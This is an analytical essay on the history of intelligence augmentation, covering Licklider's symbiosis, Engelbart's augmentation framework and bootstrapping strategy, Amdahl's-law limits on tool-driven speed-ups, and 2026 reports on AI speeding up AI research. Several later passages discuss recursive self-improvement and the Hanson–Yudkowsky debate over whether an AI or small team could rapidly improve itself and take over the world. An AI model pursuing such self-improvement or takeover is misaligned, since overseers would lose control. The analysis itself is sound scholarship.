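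Better evidence that Licklider was sincere comes from passages where he had no need to be polite. The paper's opening summary says without qualification that people will set the goals, but in the detailed account of who does what, he added "of course, at least in the early years". If he only wanted to placate AI researchers, he had already done so several pages earlier and had no need to weaken the human role again. The qualification covers goals and motivation but not criteria and evaluations, which he assigned to people a few sentences later with no time limit. The 1957 manuscript also suggests that he was sincere. Kita quotes its remark that there was "little reason to restrict either the man or the machine" to what at first looked like its own zone.

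Licklider confirmed this reading in 1988. He told Aspray and Norberg that Minsky and McCarthy had tended to see interaction as a convenience for writing AI programs, whereas he had expected a considerable interval before "machines taking over", during which working with the computer would be essential. He added that he "really believed it", though he was speaking 28 years later, and "it" may refer more to the importance of interactive computing than to the takeover. Even so, he described the end of the interval as something he had expected, and did not suggest that he had conceded it only to avoid an argument.

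Campbell, in *J. C. R. Icarus*, an essay on this passage, also reads the concession literally but finds it hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If the human's special contribution is to find the question, Campbell asks, did Licklider think computers would become better at that as well? The paper is consistent if the division of labour applies only to the interim. Licklider based it on the differences between people and the machines of 1960, and warned that general statements about computers were hazardous because their capabilities were growing almost daily. But Campbell has found a gap, since Licklider never explained how a machine would come to find questions worth asking.

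Later writers have sometimes made Licklider's forecast firmer than it was. *Paradigm shift from Human Computer Interaction to Integration* (2017), a proposal for a conference discussion, credits him with predicting three phases: interaction, symbiosis and ultra-intelligent machines. The order is roughly right, but the last term comes from I. J. Good, who published it five years after Licklider's forecast. Licklider said only that the final stage was "entirely possible".

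The tactical and sincere readings are compatible. Licklider seems to have thought it quite likely that machines would one day do without their human partners, and to have seen that saying so would spare him a quarrel. The human control in his table was therefore an interim arrangement, and he did not guarantee that it would continue afterwards. At ARPA he later funded both the partnership and the research that might end it. By Kita's count, eight of the first nine organisations his office supported in 1963 had projects related to time-sharing, and four received money for AI.

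## Engelbart's system of human, language, tools, methods and training

Licklider divided the work of thinking between people and computers. Engelbart started by asking how people deal with complicated situations at all. A person takes in information through a few senses and acts on the world through a few muscles, which aren't enough on their own to settle a company's budget. He argued that people use their inborn abilities indirectly, through means that their culture has developed. Improving those means can therefore improve human thinking.

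To show how much a culture's means matter, Engelbart imagined an "aborigine", his word for someone from a society without cars or offices. This person has the same basic abilities as a city driver but cannot drive through traffic, request a library book or call a committee meeting. Training could close the gap one step at a time. He thought everyone learns and acts in small steps, and that a culture's means break large problems into steps small enough for a person to take.

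### Four means of augmentation

Engelbart called these "augmentation means" and sorted them into four classes:

- *Artifacts* are physical objects that people design for comfort, for handling materials or for handling symbols. A pencil, a filing cabinet and a computer all count.
- *Language* is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols that stand for them. It includes charts and mathematical notation as well as English.
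- *Methodology* is the set of methods, procedures and strategies with which a person organises work towards a goal.
- *Training* brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they work in practice.

Engelbart called this the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Only the human and the artifacts are physical. The language and methods are largely things the person has learned, so the system does not divide neatly into person and equipment. Augmentation also has no distinct starting point. Engelbart thought that people who functioned well in modern society were already considerably augmented, and that the computer would join a system that had been growing for a very long time.

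The parts of Engelbart's system depend on one another. Someone comparing many figures will do better with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones, and probably better still with a graph. But a graph helps only people who have learned to read one, and drawing it takes tools and a method. Engelbart therefore wanted researchers to design the parts together and judge them by how well the whole system performed. He admitted that no existing theory could predict that performance, so researchers would have to experiment.

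### Capabilities and the executive that calls on them

Engelbart described a person's abilities as a hierarchy. Muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, strokes make up a letter, and writing a memo may be a small part of changing a policy. He distinguished three kinds of capability. An explicit-human capability operates entirely within the person, such as planning a short note in one's head. An explicit-artifact capability belongs to a device that works without human intervention, such as the typewriter linkage that prints a letter once the key is pressed. A composite capability combines the other two, and Engelbart thought that nearly everything a professional did in a working day was composite.

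The same task can be mental in one case and composite in another. Engelbart split memo-writing into planning, developing the subject, composing the text, producing a paper copy and distributing it. A person can do the planning, developing and composing mentally for a one-paragraph memo. For a complicated memo, even the planning may need pencil and paper, and then all five tasks are composite.

Someone also has to organise the five tasks by calling on the right lower capabilities in the right order and at the right time. Engelbart called the ability to do this the executive capability. It comes from habit, strategy, rules of thumb, prejudice, learned method, intuition and "unconscious dictates", and he thought it contained all the methodology in the system. He also called it the seventh capability, although he had listed only five others. The same slip appears in a shorter version published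 as a book chapter the next year, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963).

Engelbart explained why the executive matters by comparing it to a network of contractors. Each contractor plans a job, writes specifications, hires subcontractors and supervises them. Each subcontractor does the same, and only the people at the bottom produce anything. If the workers already knew what to do and when, the contractors would be unnecessary. In an H-LAM/T system one person does the thinking for every contractor, so planning and record-keeping take effort away from the problem itself. Each change of plan adds to this work, because every contractor affected has to revise specifications and records. On paper, changes often take so much work that people settle for an inflexible plan. Engelbart hoped that computers would give people "the freedom and power of disorderly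 processes", since they seldom have new insights in a convenient order.

This definition allows a computer to share the executive capability with a human. Engelbart expected significant gains even if the computer helped only with executive work, and in one scene he imagined, the computer directs a task for about a minute. But he assumed that people would supply the goals. His list of the human's roles includes policy maker and goal setter, along with clerk and janitor.

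### The writing machine

Engelbart used an imaginary typewriter to show how one modest invention could change the whole hierarchy. The machine prints each character with a special shape and invisible components in the ink, which a stylus on a wire can read. When the user runs the stylus along a line of old text, the machine types the same words into the new draft, a paper version of copy and paste. If the stylus moves faster than the keys, the machine stores the words.

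The machine's immediate benefit is less retyping, but it also allows a new way of composing. A writer can put down thoughts in any order, look them over for further ideas, and assemble the next draft from pieces of the last one. Because reordering is easy, the writer can follow a more tangled line of thought before tidying it up. Records of every kind also become easier to update, so it becomes practical to keep special files that current work uses and adds to. Those files make still more complex procedures possible.

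Changes can also spread downwards, when a new high-level capability gives people a use for something that was always possible at a lower level. Engelbart gave no example of this for the writing machine, but one would be typing each idea on its own line so that the stylus can pick it up cleanly. Typists could always have done this, but they had little to gain from it until they kept such files.

Engelbart had wanted such a device himself. For eight years he had kept notes on edge-notched cards, usually one thought or fact per card, which he sorted with a needle. He once used them to plan a memo on the status of a research project. The cards fell into three groups: what the memo should achieve, how to organise it, and what to put in it. Each group mixed candidate statements for the final version with considerations about what those statements should include. Copying and editing text from card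 to card was so tedious that he wished for a copying device, which he thought a professional could afford. When a new consideration made him change a statement, he also had trouble remembering why he had settled on it. The bookkeeping left him too little time and attention for the memo.

A long fictional demonstration in the report shows what might develop from easier handling of text. Joe, a practised user of a future system, has a visitor dictate some rambling statements and then rearrange them on a screen. He points out that an argument is rarely a simple chain. For example, statement B may depend on A, E on B, C and D, and F on A, D and E. On paper the writer lists the statements in order, and a reader who doubts F has to work out which of the five earlier ones support it. Joe links each statement to those it depends on. If he asks "How come?" about F, the computer shows only A, D and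 E. If he asks "So what?" about a statement, it follows the links the other way and shows the statements that depend on it.

Joe plans his work in the same way. He wants to reverse two steps in his routine for filing stray thoughts, and asks the computer what depends on their order. In about three seconds it finds that the change would cripple a feature of his planning review. With paper notes, he might have discovered this only after the review went wrong.

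Engelbart expected each improvement to lead to others because the way people handle symbols affects which concepts they can build, and those concepts affect how well they understand a problem. Better understanding then lets them develop and use more powerful ways of handling symbols. He complained that most people imagined only a "one-pass improvement", in which the computer speeds up what they already do. But he didn't estimate how much each pass would add, and such a loop can stall if each gain is smaller than the last.

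Each step from easy copying to better arguments is plausible, but people may not do what the tools make practical. Someone could use the writing machine only to produce the same memos faster. Engelbart himself expected ordinary buyers to change their habits gradually, and thought that even if a good mechanical card system went on sale, researchers would still have to work out how to use it well. He had run into the limits of paper with his own cards, but neither that experience nor Joe's fictional successes show that removing those limits leads to better conclusions.

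### The pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart's system assumes that the way people handle symbols outside the head affects how they think. He made this assumption explicit by describing how human thought developed. In the simplest stage, people handle concepts without words. Someone lets a door swing shut, pictures the person behind with hot coffee and sticky pastries, and reaches back to stop it. Next come symbols in the mind, which allow a shepherd to remember the number 27 instead of what each sheep looks like. Then people move symbols outside the head, with a stick in the sand or a pencil on paper. Computers would begin a fourth stage, in which a machine stores, moves and transforms the symbols at a person's direction. Engelbart presented the existing stages as history in 1962, but by 1963 he was calling the progression "not necessarily historical".

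Engelbart then turned to the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who hypothesized that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart knew the objection that people will find an easy way to express any concept they often need. He replied that English had changed far less since Shakespeare than daily life had, or nobody could still read Shakespeare, and that it was therefore unlikely to be the best possible language for modern problems. This argument supports his hope of designing a better language, but it does not show that English prevents people from thinking certain things.

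Engelbart's neo-Whorfian hypothesis adds tools to Whorf's account. It holds that "the means by which individuals control the external manipulation of symbols" directly affect a culture's language and its capability for effective intellectual activity as both evolve. If Whorf was also right, a new writing tool would influence thought directly as well as through language.

To explore what this might imply, Engelbart made an existing writing tool worse, which he found simpler than imagining a better one. He and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick, wrote a passage with it, and compared the result with typing and ordinary pencil writing. The brick made writing slower and less precise, and a writer who hurried had to make the letters larger. Writing the passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm. The purpose, according to a caption, was to "de-augment" the individual.

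Engelbart then asked how civilisation would have developed if people as intelligent as ourselves had never had a handier pencil. He thought governments and merchants would have kept very different records, and society would have taken a different form as a result. The effort would have discouraged many people from doing calculations and writing out careful arguments. Written symbols would probably have needed less hand movement.

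The test illustrates the hypothesis but can't prove it, because it measured only handwriting, while the hypothesis concerns how languages and intellectual abilities develop over generations. Nobody compared the quality of arguments that people wrote with and without the brick, and Engelbart imagined the consequences for civilisation. People who had used heavy pencils for centuries might have adapted by training their memories, counting with pebbles or leaving the writing to specialists. Even if a very bad tool holds thinking back, a tool much better than a pencil might not advance it as much, because the benefit could level off once people can write about as fast as they think.

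Engelbart claimed only that the exercise gave "little intuitive substantiation" to the hypothesis, presumably meaning a little. He wanted to find ways to demonstrate the hypothesis. Researchers could, for example, give comparable groups the same hard problem but different ways to rearrange their notes, and compare the solutions. That would test the effect on individuals, but not the claim about how cultures evolve.

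The 1963 chapter keeps the hypothesis but omits the brick test. Instead, Engelbart used another invention from the original report, a cheap pocket device that could find and display any dictionary definition in less than three seconds. He asked how vocabulary, schools and organisations would change if everybody had one. The omission does not necessarily mean that he had lost faith in the brick test, since he credited Rowena Swanson, of the Air Force research office, with extracting and organising the material for the chapter.

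### Accepting "intelligence amplification"

People joked several times during the study that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he traced to Ashby. At first he rejected the term because he thought the only hope lay in a better match between existing human intelligence and the problems people faced, rather than in "making man more intelligent".

Engelbart changed his mind after considering where a computer's apparent intelligence comes from. A programmer can explain an impressive program by breaking it into smaller functions, down to single machine commands. A machine designer can explain those commands in terms of units such as adders and registers, a logic designer can explain the units in terms of gates, and a circuit engineer can explain the gates in terms of transistors and resistors. Physicists can continue until nobody knows how to explain the next layer.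 Nobody finds a single part at any level that contains the intelligence. Engelbart concluded that it was spread throughout the hierarchy and depended on organisation. He called this principle synergism, meaning that parts acting together have a greater effect than the sum of what they do separately. He reasoned that human intelligence must arise from nerve cells in the same way.

If organisation produces intelligence, then organising a person's abilities at a still higher level, with the help of language, tools and methods, should produce more of it. Engelbart accepted Ashby's term in this sense, and immediately added that doing so "does not imply any attempt to increase native human intelligence". Language, artifacts, methodology and training amplify the person's own intelligence, and the amplified intelligence belongs to the H-LAM/T system as a whole. In 1963 he wrote that he had come to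 accept the term "in a special sense". He also remarked that the development of "artificial intelligence" had been going on for centuries, since cultures had been building such amplifiers all along.

Engelbart took the term "intelligence amplification" from Ashby but little of the theory. He did not measure amplification in bits, and he explained it by organisation, whereas Ashby had explained it by selection. Ashby's solver could find a good answer while its user understood no more than before, but Engelbart wanted the user's understanding to improve as well.

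His condition accurately describes the 1962 programme if "native" means inborn. Everything Engelbart proposed to build would either stay outside the skull or be learned. But Engelbart never defined "native", and a related term in the report, "basic", has no fixed boundary. A "basic" capability is one that researchers cannot usefully change by the methods they are willing to consider, and he allowed that those methods might sometimes include special drugs.

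The amplified intelligence is harder to attribute to the system alone. Engelbart assumed that the decisive step in solving a complex problem comes from the person's "mental structure", the organised ideas and associations that support understanding and judgement. Most of what the system does beforehand serves to develop that structure. Switching off the computer removes its storage and calculating power, but a person who has learned to see arguments as networks may go on seeing them that way. Engelbart's augmentation therefore changes the thinker in the same way education does, though he did not propose to change the ability the person was born with.

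### Whether intelligence is the limit

In the report's introduction, Engelbart claimed more boldly that a person's intellectual effectiveness today "has little likelihood of being intelligence limited". He added that dozens of disciplines could help improve the means of augmentation and that each improvement would trigger others. He saw no particular reason not to expect gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

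Taken strictly, the claim means that extra intelligence would make little or no difference, just as a more powerful engine doesn't help a car stuck behind a tractor. It could also mean that intelligence matters but people can gain a great deal without raising it. This weaker claim is easy to support, since the same person can do harder arithmetic with Arabic numerals and a pencil than with Roman numerals and no pencil. Such examples show that better notation and tools brought large gains in the past, but they don't show how much room for improvement remained in 1962.

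The strict meaning conflicts with other parts of Engelbart's report. He wrote that he needed his cards because his mental processes were not powerful enough to do without them, and that this would probably always be true. He described human capability as finite, with planning and doing competing for it. He also observed that memory, intelligence and pattern perception affect every level of the hierarchy, so their effects compound.

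Engelbart gave no figures for this, but a made-up example shows how much it could matter. Suppose a task has ten levels and a better memory makes a person 10 per cent more effective at each. If the gains multiply, the person becomes 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as effective at the whole task. On those assumptions, native ability would be one of the most valuable things to improve. Engelbart concluded more cautiously that a system for maximum effectiveness should develop these powers as fully as possible through training, "special mental tricks", improved language and new methods.

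Gains from tools compound too, since a computer can also help at every level of the hierarchy. In 1962 engineers could build better computers, while nobody had a comparable way to raise native intelligence. The claim is therefore most convincing as a judgement about where to look for gains first. Engelbart could be right to leave native intelligence alone even if it did limit people, and someone who accepted his whole account of the hierarchy could still decide that raising native intelligence was worth trying.

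Researchers could separate the two meanings by giving people of different measured ability the same tools, methods and training, and checking whether ability still predicted their results. Everyone should do about equally well if the means were the only limit, but the ablest people should pull further ahead if native powers compound. The report contains no such experiment, though Engelbart presented his whole approach as a hypothesis and called for testing it and measuring any gains.

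### One system or two partners

Engelbart knew Licklider's paper and credited him with "the most general clear case for the modern computer" as an aid to people at work. Both men wanted a computer to help a person from minute to minute and expected the person to set the goals. But Licklider divided the work between two partners, the person and the computer, while Engelbart treated the person, language, tools, methods and training as one system and asked how to improve its performance.

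In Engelbart's examples, the work continually crosses the boundary between the human and the artifacts, which he said had existed for as long as people had used tools. In one example, an architect tries out a building on a screen about three feet wide. He enters the thickness of the floor and the height of the walls, and the computer draws them on a steep hillside. He asks to see the building from the road above. When he checks for glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect knew that glare could blind a driver and the computer did the geometry, so the capability to prevent the accident belongs to the two together. Engelbart called the computer a "clerk", a humbler word than Licklider's "colleague", although it takes part in almost every step.

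Licklider wanted engineers to adapt computers to people, while Engelbart was also willing to redesign the user's habits and vocabulary. Joe, his fictional augmented user, has a set of keys that gives each hand more than a thousand single-stroke signals, and some of his definitions are in an artificial language. Joe thinks that augmented people should write their own programs, just as the owner of a home workshop should know how to adjust the tools. Engelbart tried to make this less daunting by having Joe report that sociologists, biologists and lawyers, also fictional, had acquired useful skills in only fifteen hours.

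Engelbart's unit is the whole system, so augmentation can happen without a computer, as his notched cards had already shown on a small scale. Because Licklider's symbiosis requires a computer, he could ask when the machine could work without its human partner. That question has no obvious place in Engelbart's framework, which combines the capabilities of the human and the artifacts into a single performance that could keep improving even if the human did a smaller share of the work.

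## Using better tools to build better tools

Engelbart expected people and their tools to keep improving together, and in the last part of his 1962 report he explained how researchers could speed this up. He proposed that they make their first tools for computer programmers, especially those building the tools. Each improvement would then make the next one easier to build. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of his plan, and later called the strategy bootstrapping.

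### Why programmers came first

Engelbart gave nine reasons for choosing programmers, several of which concerned running experiments. A programmer can work on a large, realistic problem alone and without much reference material. Programs have an exact grammar, so a computer can do useful work on them more easily than on ordinary prose. Programmers are also easier to compare than most professionals, because few other professions can test their solutions as rigorously as by asking "Does it actually work?" They already used computers and formal methods, so the new tools would seem less strange to them.

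The ninth reason was regenerative, in that augmentation research needed a great deal of programming, so a tool that helped programmers would also help the research. Engelbart thought the same was true of the whole field, because his researchers were building tools for people who worked on complex intellectual problems, and so were making "better tools for a class to which they themselves belong".

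This changed how Engelbart wanted to run the research. He had once recommended controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he preferred to let four to six energetic people work freely, starting with simple ways of writing and rearranging symbols and working up to programming. They would get good at whatever kind of programming their research required. They might write programs that searched other programs for the cause of a fault, or "super-compilers" that helped a person turn a loose specification into working code. He compared the result to rough scaffolding. The group could climb it quickly for a higher view, which might make some of their first ideas obsolete before anyone had built them properly.

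He asked for enough formal method to tell when an improvement had occurred and which of two innovations was worth more. Beyond that, he expected the gains to be obvious, and if they were not after a year or so, he thought the group should bring in more science.

That is a weak test, because the people judging the tools also made them. Even programmers with no such stake can misjudge their own speed. In an early 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, open-source developers worked about 20 per cent more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster.

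### How the four activities feed one another

Engelbart called the work of this first group activity A1. He thought it "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely", but once it had shown that augmentation worked, he wanted to reorganise the programme around three further activities:

- *A2* builds tools for the researchers in A2 and A3.
- *A3* turns the results into practical systems for people outside the laboratory, beginning with programmers.
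- *A4* gets the new techniques accepted and applied to society's most critical problems.

A2 drives the plan because it uses its own products. Engelbart described it as "lifting itself by the bootstraps up the scale of intellectual capability", while A3 passed the benefits on to the world. He suspected that by then A4 might have the hardest job, and wanted A3 to give it special help.

He also planned for outsiders to join the loop. The first general system, CAUG-I (pronounced "cog-one"), would contain a basic set of tools for structuring arguments and plans, and a second set for making more tools. A biologist could use the second set to adapt the system to biology. Each later version would be more powerful.

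By 1968 Engelbart's laboratory described its members as both the researchers and the subjects of their experiment, and acknowledged that their system would therefore suit a team that develops systems. This helped them use their tools to build better ones, but it made the results harder to generalise, because a tool that programmers have shaped around their own habits may do much less for an attorney.

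### Improving how organisations improve

Engelbart lost his laboratory in the 1970s but kept the strategy. In the late 1980s he and his daughter Christina founded the Bootstrap Institute to promote it to companies and public bodies. *Publications (Summary)*, a list of his writings, includes a 1991 strategic framework called "Bootstrapping Organizations into the 21st Century".

By then he was describing an organisation's work on three levels. Level A is its ordinary business, level B is improving A, and level C is improving B. In a hospital, for example, A is treating patients and B might be introducing a better records system. C would be finding better ways to choose and introduce such changes, perhaps by trying them on one ward first and comparing results with other hospitals.

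A made-up calculation shows why Engelbart thought C deserved so much attention. If B makes an organisation 5 per cent more capable every year, it will be about 1.6 times as capable after ten years. If C also raises that rate by one percentage point each year, from 5 per cent in the first year to 14 per cent in the tenth, the organisation will be about 2.5 times as capable. However, nothing in the scheme ensures that C can keep raising the rate.

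Engelbart also argued that organisations which compete at level A can cooperate at level C, because they need many of the same improvements in how they improve. He hoped this cooperation would raise their "collective IQ", his term for how well a group uses its combined perception, memory and reasoning to deal with an important problem. The emphasis on his inventions tends to obscure this aim. The Doug Engelbart Institute points out that most of his awards were for technology, although technology was not the main focus of his research.

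The labels can be confusing because A1 to A4 in 1962 were activities in a research programme, while the later A, B and C were levels of work in any organisation. A2 came closest to level C because its researchers built tools for people who build tools.

### The work that tools leave to people

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at designing machines designs a still better one, resembles Engelbart's plan in that the improver benefits from the improvement. But Good's improver is a machine that can redesign its own mind. Engelbart's loop includes a person as well as tools, and although training and better methods can change how that person works, the person still has the brain they were born with.

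The difference matters because of the work that tools don't speed up. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and that a tool can do 40 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 40 days shrink to 4, but the other 60 remain, so the project takes 64 days. The laboratory has become 100 ÷ 64, or about 1.56, times as fast. If the tool did its share instantly, the project would still take 60 days, and the gain would be only 1.67. In general:

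overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − share of the work covered) + share covered ÷ speed of the tool)

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. It also applies to a laboratory. If the tool covers 90 per cent of the work and is still ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days and the overall gain is about 5.3. Coverage can matter more than speed. A tenfold tool that covers half the work gives a gain of 1.82, more than an infinitely fast tool that covers 40 per cent.

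Now suppose the laboratory's project is to build its next set of tools. Each set is ten times as fast as the last at the work it covers, but the share of the work it covers never changes. The table shows how many days the laboratory needs to build each set.

| Share of the work covered | First set | Second set | Third set | Fourth set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 100 | 64 | 60.4 | 60.04 |
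| 90 per cent | 100 | 19 | 10.9 | 10.09 |
| 100 per cent | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the first two rows, each new set saves less time than the one before, and soon almost none, because every set still needs 60 or 10 days of work that only people can do. In the last row, the times add up to about 111 days however many sets follow, which is a small-scale version of Good's explosion. The example is optimistic because it assumes that a tenfold improvement never gets harder to find. Even a machine working alone might have to wait for factories to make chips or for experiments to finish, so it too could have some work that better tools would not shorten.

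Engelbart could object that the share need not stay fixed. He wanted to move work from people to computers whenever it helped, and to improve the human part as well. In the fictional demonstration in his report, the computer reviews a record of how the team built an argument and identifies the steps that contributed most, and the team uses the results to improve its methods. Such changes could take a laboratory from the first row of the table to the second. But the tools would have to take over everything the people do, including deciding what to build, to reach the third row, and Engelbart never proposed that.

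### Hanson's test case

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, an old regular of the Extropians list, debated with Yudkowsky how fast machines could improve themselves, on a blog they shared. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another, and pull so far ahead that it more or less takes over the world. He asked what would make such a plan believable and offered Engelbart's laboratory as the closest real case.

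Engelbart understood early that computer tools could improve one another, foresaw in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team that built them. If a head start on a better way of growing were enough, his team was a good candidate to displace a large part of the existing economy, as farmers had displaced hunters and industry had displaced farming. He never suggested that it would, and Hanson (2008) points out in *Friendly Teams* that it "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

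Hanson doubted that Engelbart failed because he lacked a few key ideas, and thought that traveling through time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have made little difference. Effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson then used the example to question the fear that a single AI mind, or a small team of them, could rapidly improve itself and take over the world. He asked why anyone should find that reasonable if the UberTool plan was not.

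The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Nobody seems to have measured how productive Engelbart's group was compared with similar groups, and a loop stops when funding runs out, whatever its potential. Still, a team several times as productive as its rivals should have found it easier than most to attract funding or sell what it made. The group's decline is therefore evidence against a very strong loop, but it provides little evidence either way about a modest one.

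### "Insufficiently recursive"

Yudkowsky accepted that Engelbart's laboratory had not taken off, and answered that its loop of using tools to build better tools was "insufficiently recursive". A computer might give its user a 10 per cent advantage on various problems, but it did not help with much of the work, and a computer mouse could not design a better mouse. The laboratory also could not keep most of what it learned private, so others benefited too.

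He described this with a number, *k*, analogous to the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor. If each improvement leads to further improvements *k* times its own size, and *k* is less than 1, the total gain is the first gain multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). The total is 1.25 times the first gain when *k* is 0.2, and ten times when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

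Yudkowsky illustrated a small *k* with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A programmer could run such a compiler on itself to make it faster. The gains usually stop there, because the faster version makes the same improvements as before, only sooner. Yudkowsky reckoned that even if the extra speed let it find more improvements, a first gain of 20 per cent would grow to 24 and then 24.8, but never pass 25.

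He thought that changes to the mind itself could behave differently, because the mind produces all the other improvements. He asked readers to imagine that Engelbart's IQ had risen by one point with each click of his mouse. After a few dozen clicks, Engelbart would have been far better at choosing what to build next and deciding how to use the mouse. Engelbart had excluded this kind of change when he accepted the term "intelligence amplification" only on the condition that native intelligence stayed the same.

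Yudkowsky's own best example complicates this. In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules it used for revising rules. It became champion at a space-war game called *Traveller*, though it had never played a human before. Because EURISKO could change its own methods without a person in between, its loop of self-improvement was tighter than any in Engelbart's laboratory. Yet it ran out of improvements, even with Lenat pruning its rules. Yudkowsky concluded that it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. The ability to revise itself is therefore not enough for a program to keep improving, because it also has to be good at finding improvements. Calling that ability "insight" doesn't explain how much of it a machine would need.

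Hanson was not persuaded. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why the word "recursive" should apply only to changes in mental architecture, since many past innovations had opened up new things for people to improve. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the gain that people can reinvest in making better tools, which is smaller than the gain in office work generally. He said he had started to read Engelbart's "vast proposal-paper" and had meant the 10 per cent as a generous guess at how much a computer enhanced intelligence.

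The disagreement is partly about what Engelbart's laboratory tested. It tested whether a small group with unaltered brains could get far ahead of everyone else by improving its tools, and the group did not. Hanson could reasonably ask anyone who expected a different result from AI to explain the difference. Yudkowsky pointed to the ability to redesign a mind, but nobody in Menlo Park had that ability, so Engelbart's history cannot show whether the difference is large enough to change the result.

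### Computing as a whole

One participant in the same discussion replied that both men were looking at too small a unit. Computers help engineers design better computers, editors help programmers write better editors, and each kind of tool helps with the others. In this view, people and machines across the industry have been building the next generation of both for decades, which one laboratory could not do.

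This reply preserves bootstrapping as an account of how computing developed. Engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on the previous one, and no team could lay out a modern chip by hand. The reply also fits Hanson's explanation, since the industry supplied the large community and the thousands of small insights. Engelbart had moved in the same direction when he urged organisations to cooperate at level C.

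The history of the computer industry gives less support to the idea of a sudden takeoff. Another participant objected that editors do not help much in building better editors, because that takes better concepts, and a moderately good editor is enough for writing them down. The industry also attracted more engineers and money every decade, so feedback cannot explain all of its growth. Its history shows that the loop exists, but to find the loop's strength, *k*, one would have to know how fast the tools would have improved with the same people and money but without the help of earlier tools.

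### AI systems and AI research in 2026

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, but measurements of the effect do not all agree, even within one company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the research were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Decrypt's article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

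The other 12 per cent is a share of changes, so it can't be used in the formula, which requires a share of working time. Using it would give a gain of no more than 1.14, but that ignores any time saved on changes that still needed a human. A programmer could, for example, spend two minutes steering a change that once took a day.

A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more impressed. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news item on the same interview, adds that Google does not intend to remove human oversight completely.

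What Kavukcuoglu described in the interview is closer to Engelbart's bootstrapping than to Good's explosion, because scientists are still in the loop. This also makes his statement easier to reconcile with the October report. AI can contribute a good deal to progress without raising the overall pace, for instance if the remaining problems are getting harder, and Google had released newer models since the report. The report is better evidence about pace because it assessed pace directly, while the interview concerned the company's recent successes.

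Evidence from Anthropic, a rival laboratory, points to a real acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which a METR team examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates from March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

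If AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast as before, and progress depended only on how fast people work, the formula would imply that AI covered at least 44 per cent of the work, however fast the AI was. The real relation is less direct because progress also depends on computing power.

The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

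METR saw no obvious bottleneck to the pace rising further over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds is also what separates the rows of the table. A twofold gain can come from a tool that covers a little over half the work and then stops, or it can be an early stage in a process that goes on to cover the rest.

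Finding new ideas is one part of AI research that AI did not yet do well in the autumn of 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which recent models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains. As long as people have to supply most of the better ideas, running experiments faster will not remove the wait for those ideas.

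## How the 1960s ideas reached the writers of the 1990s

When Vinge described interfaces and networks as a way to create superhuman minds, Engelbart had been working on both for about thirty years. The claim that Vinge and the Extropians took up Engelbart's ideas, or Licklider's, needs evidence, and a citation would be the clearest. A personal or institutional link shows only that a writer had the chance to learn of an idea. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence, because people pick up words without knowing who used them first. Some of the resemblance may also be coincidence, since anyone who compares people with computers will notice that they are good at different things.

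### What Engelbart and Vinge cited

Engelbart's influences are easy to trace because he cited Ashby on the intelligence amplifier, Licklider on symbiosis, and a 1958 paper by I. J. Good in his 1962 report.

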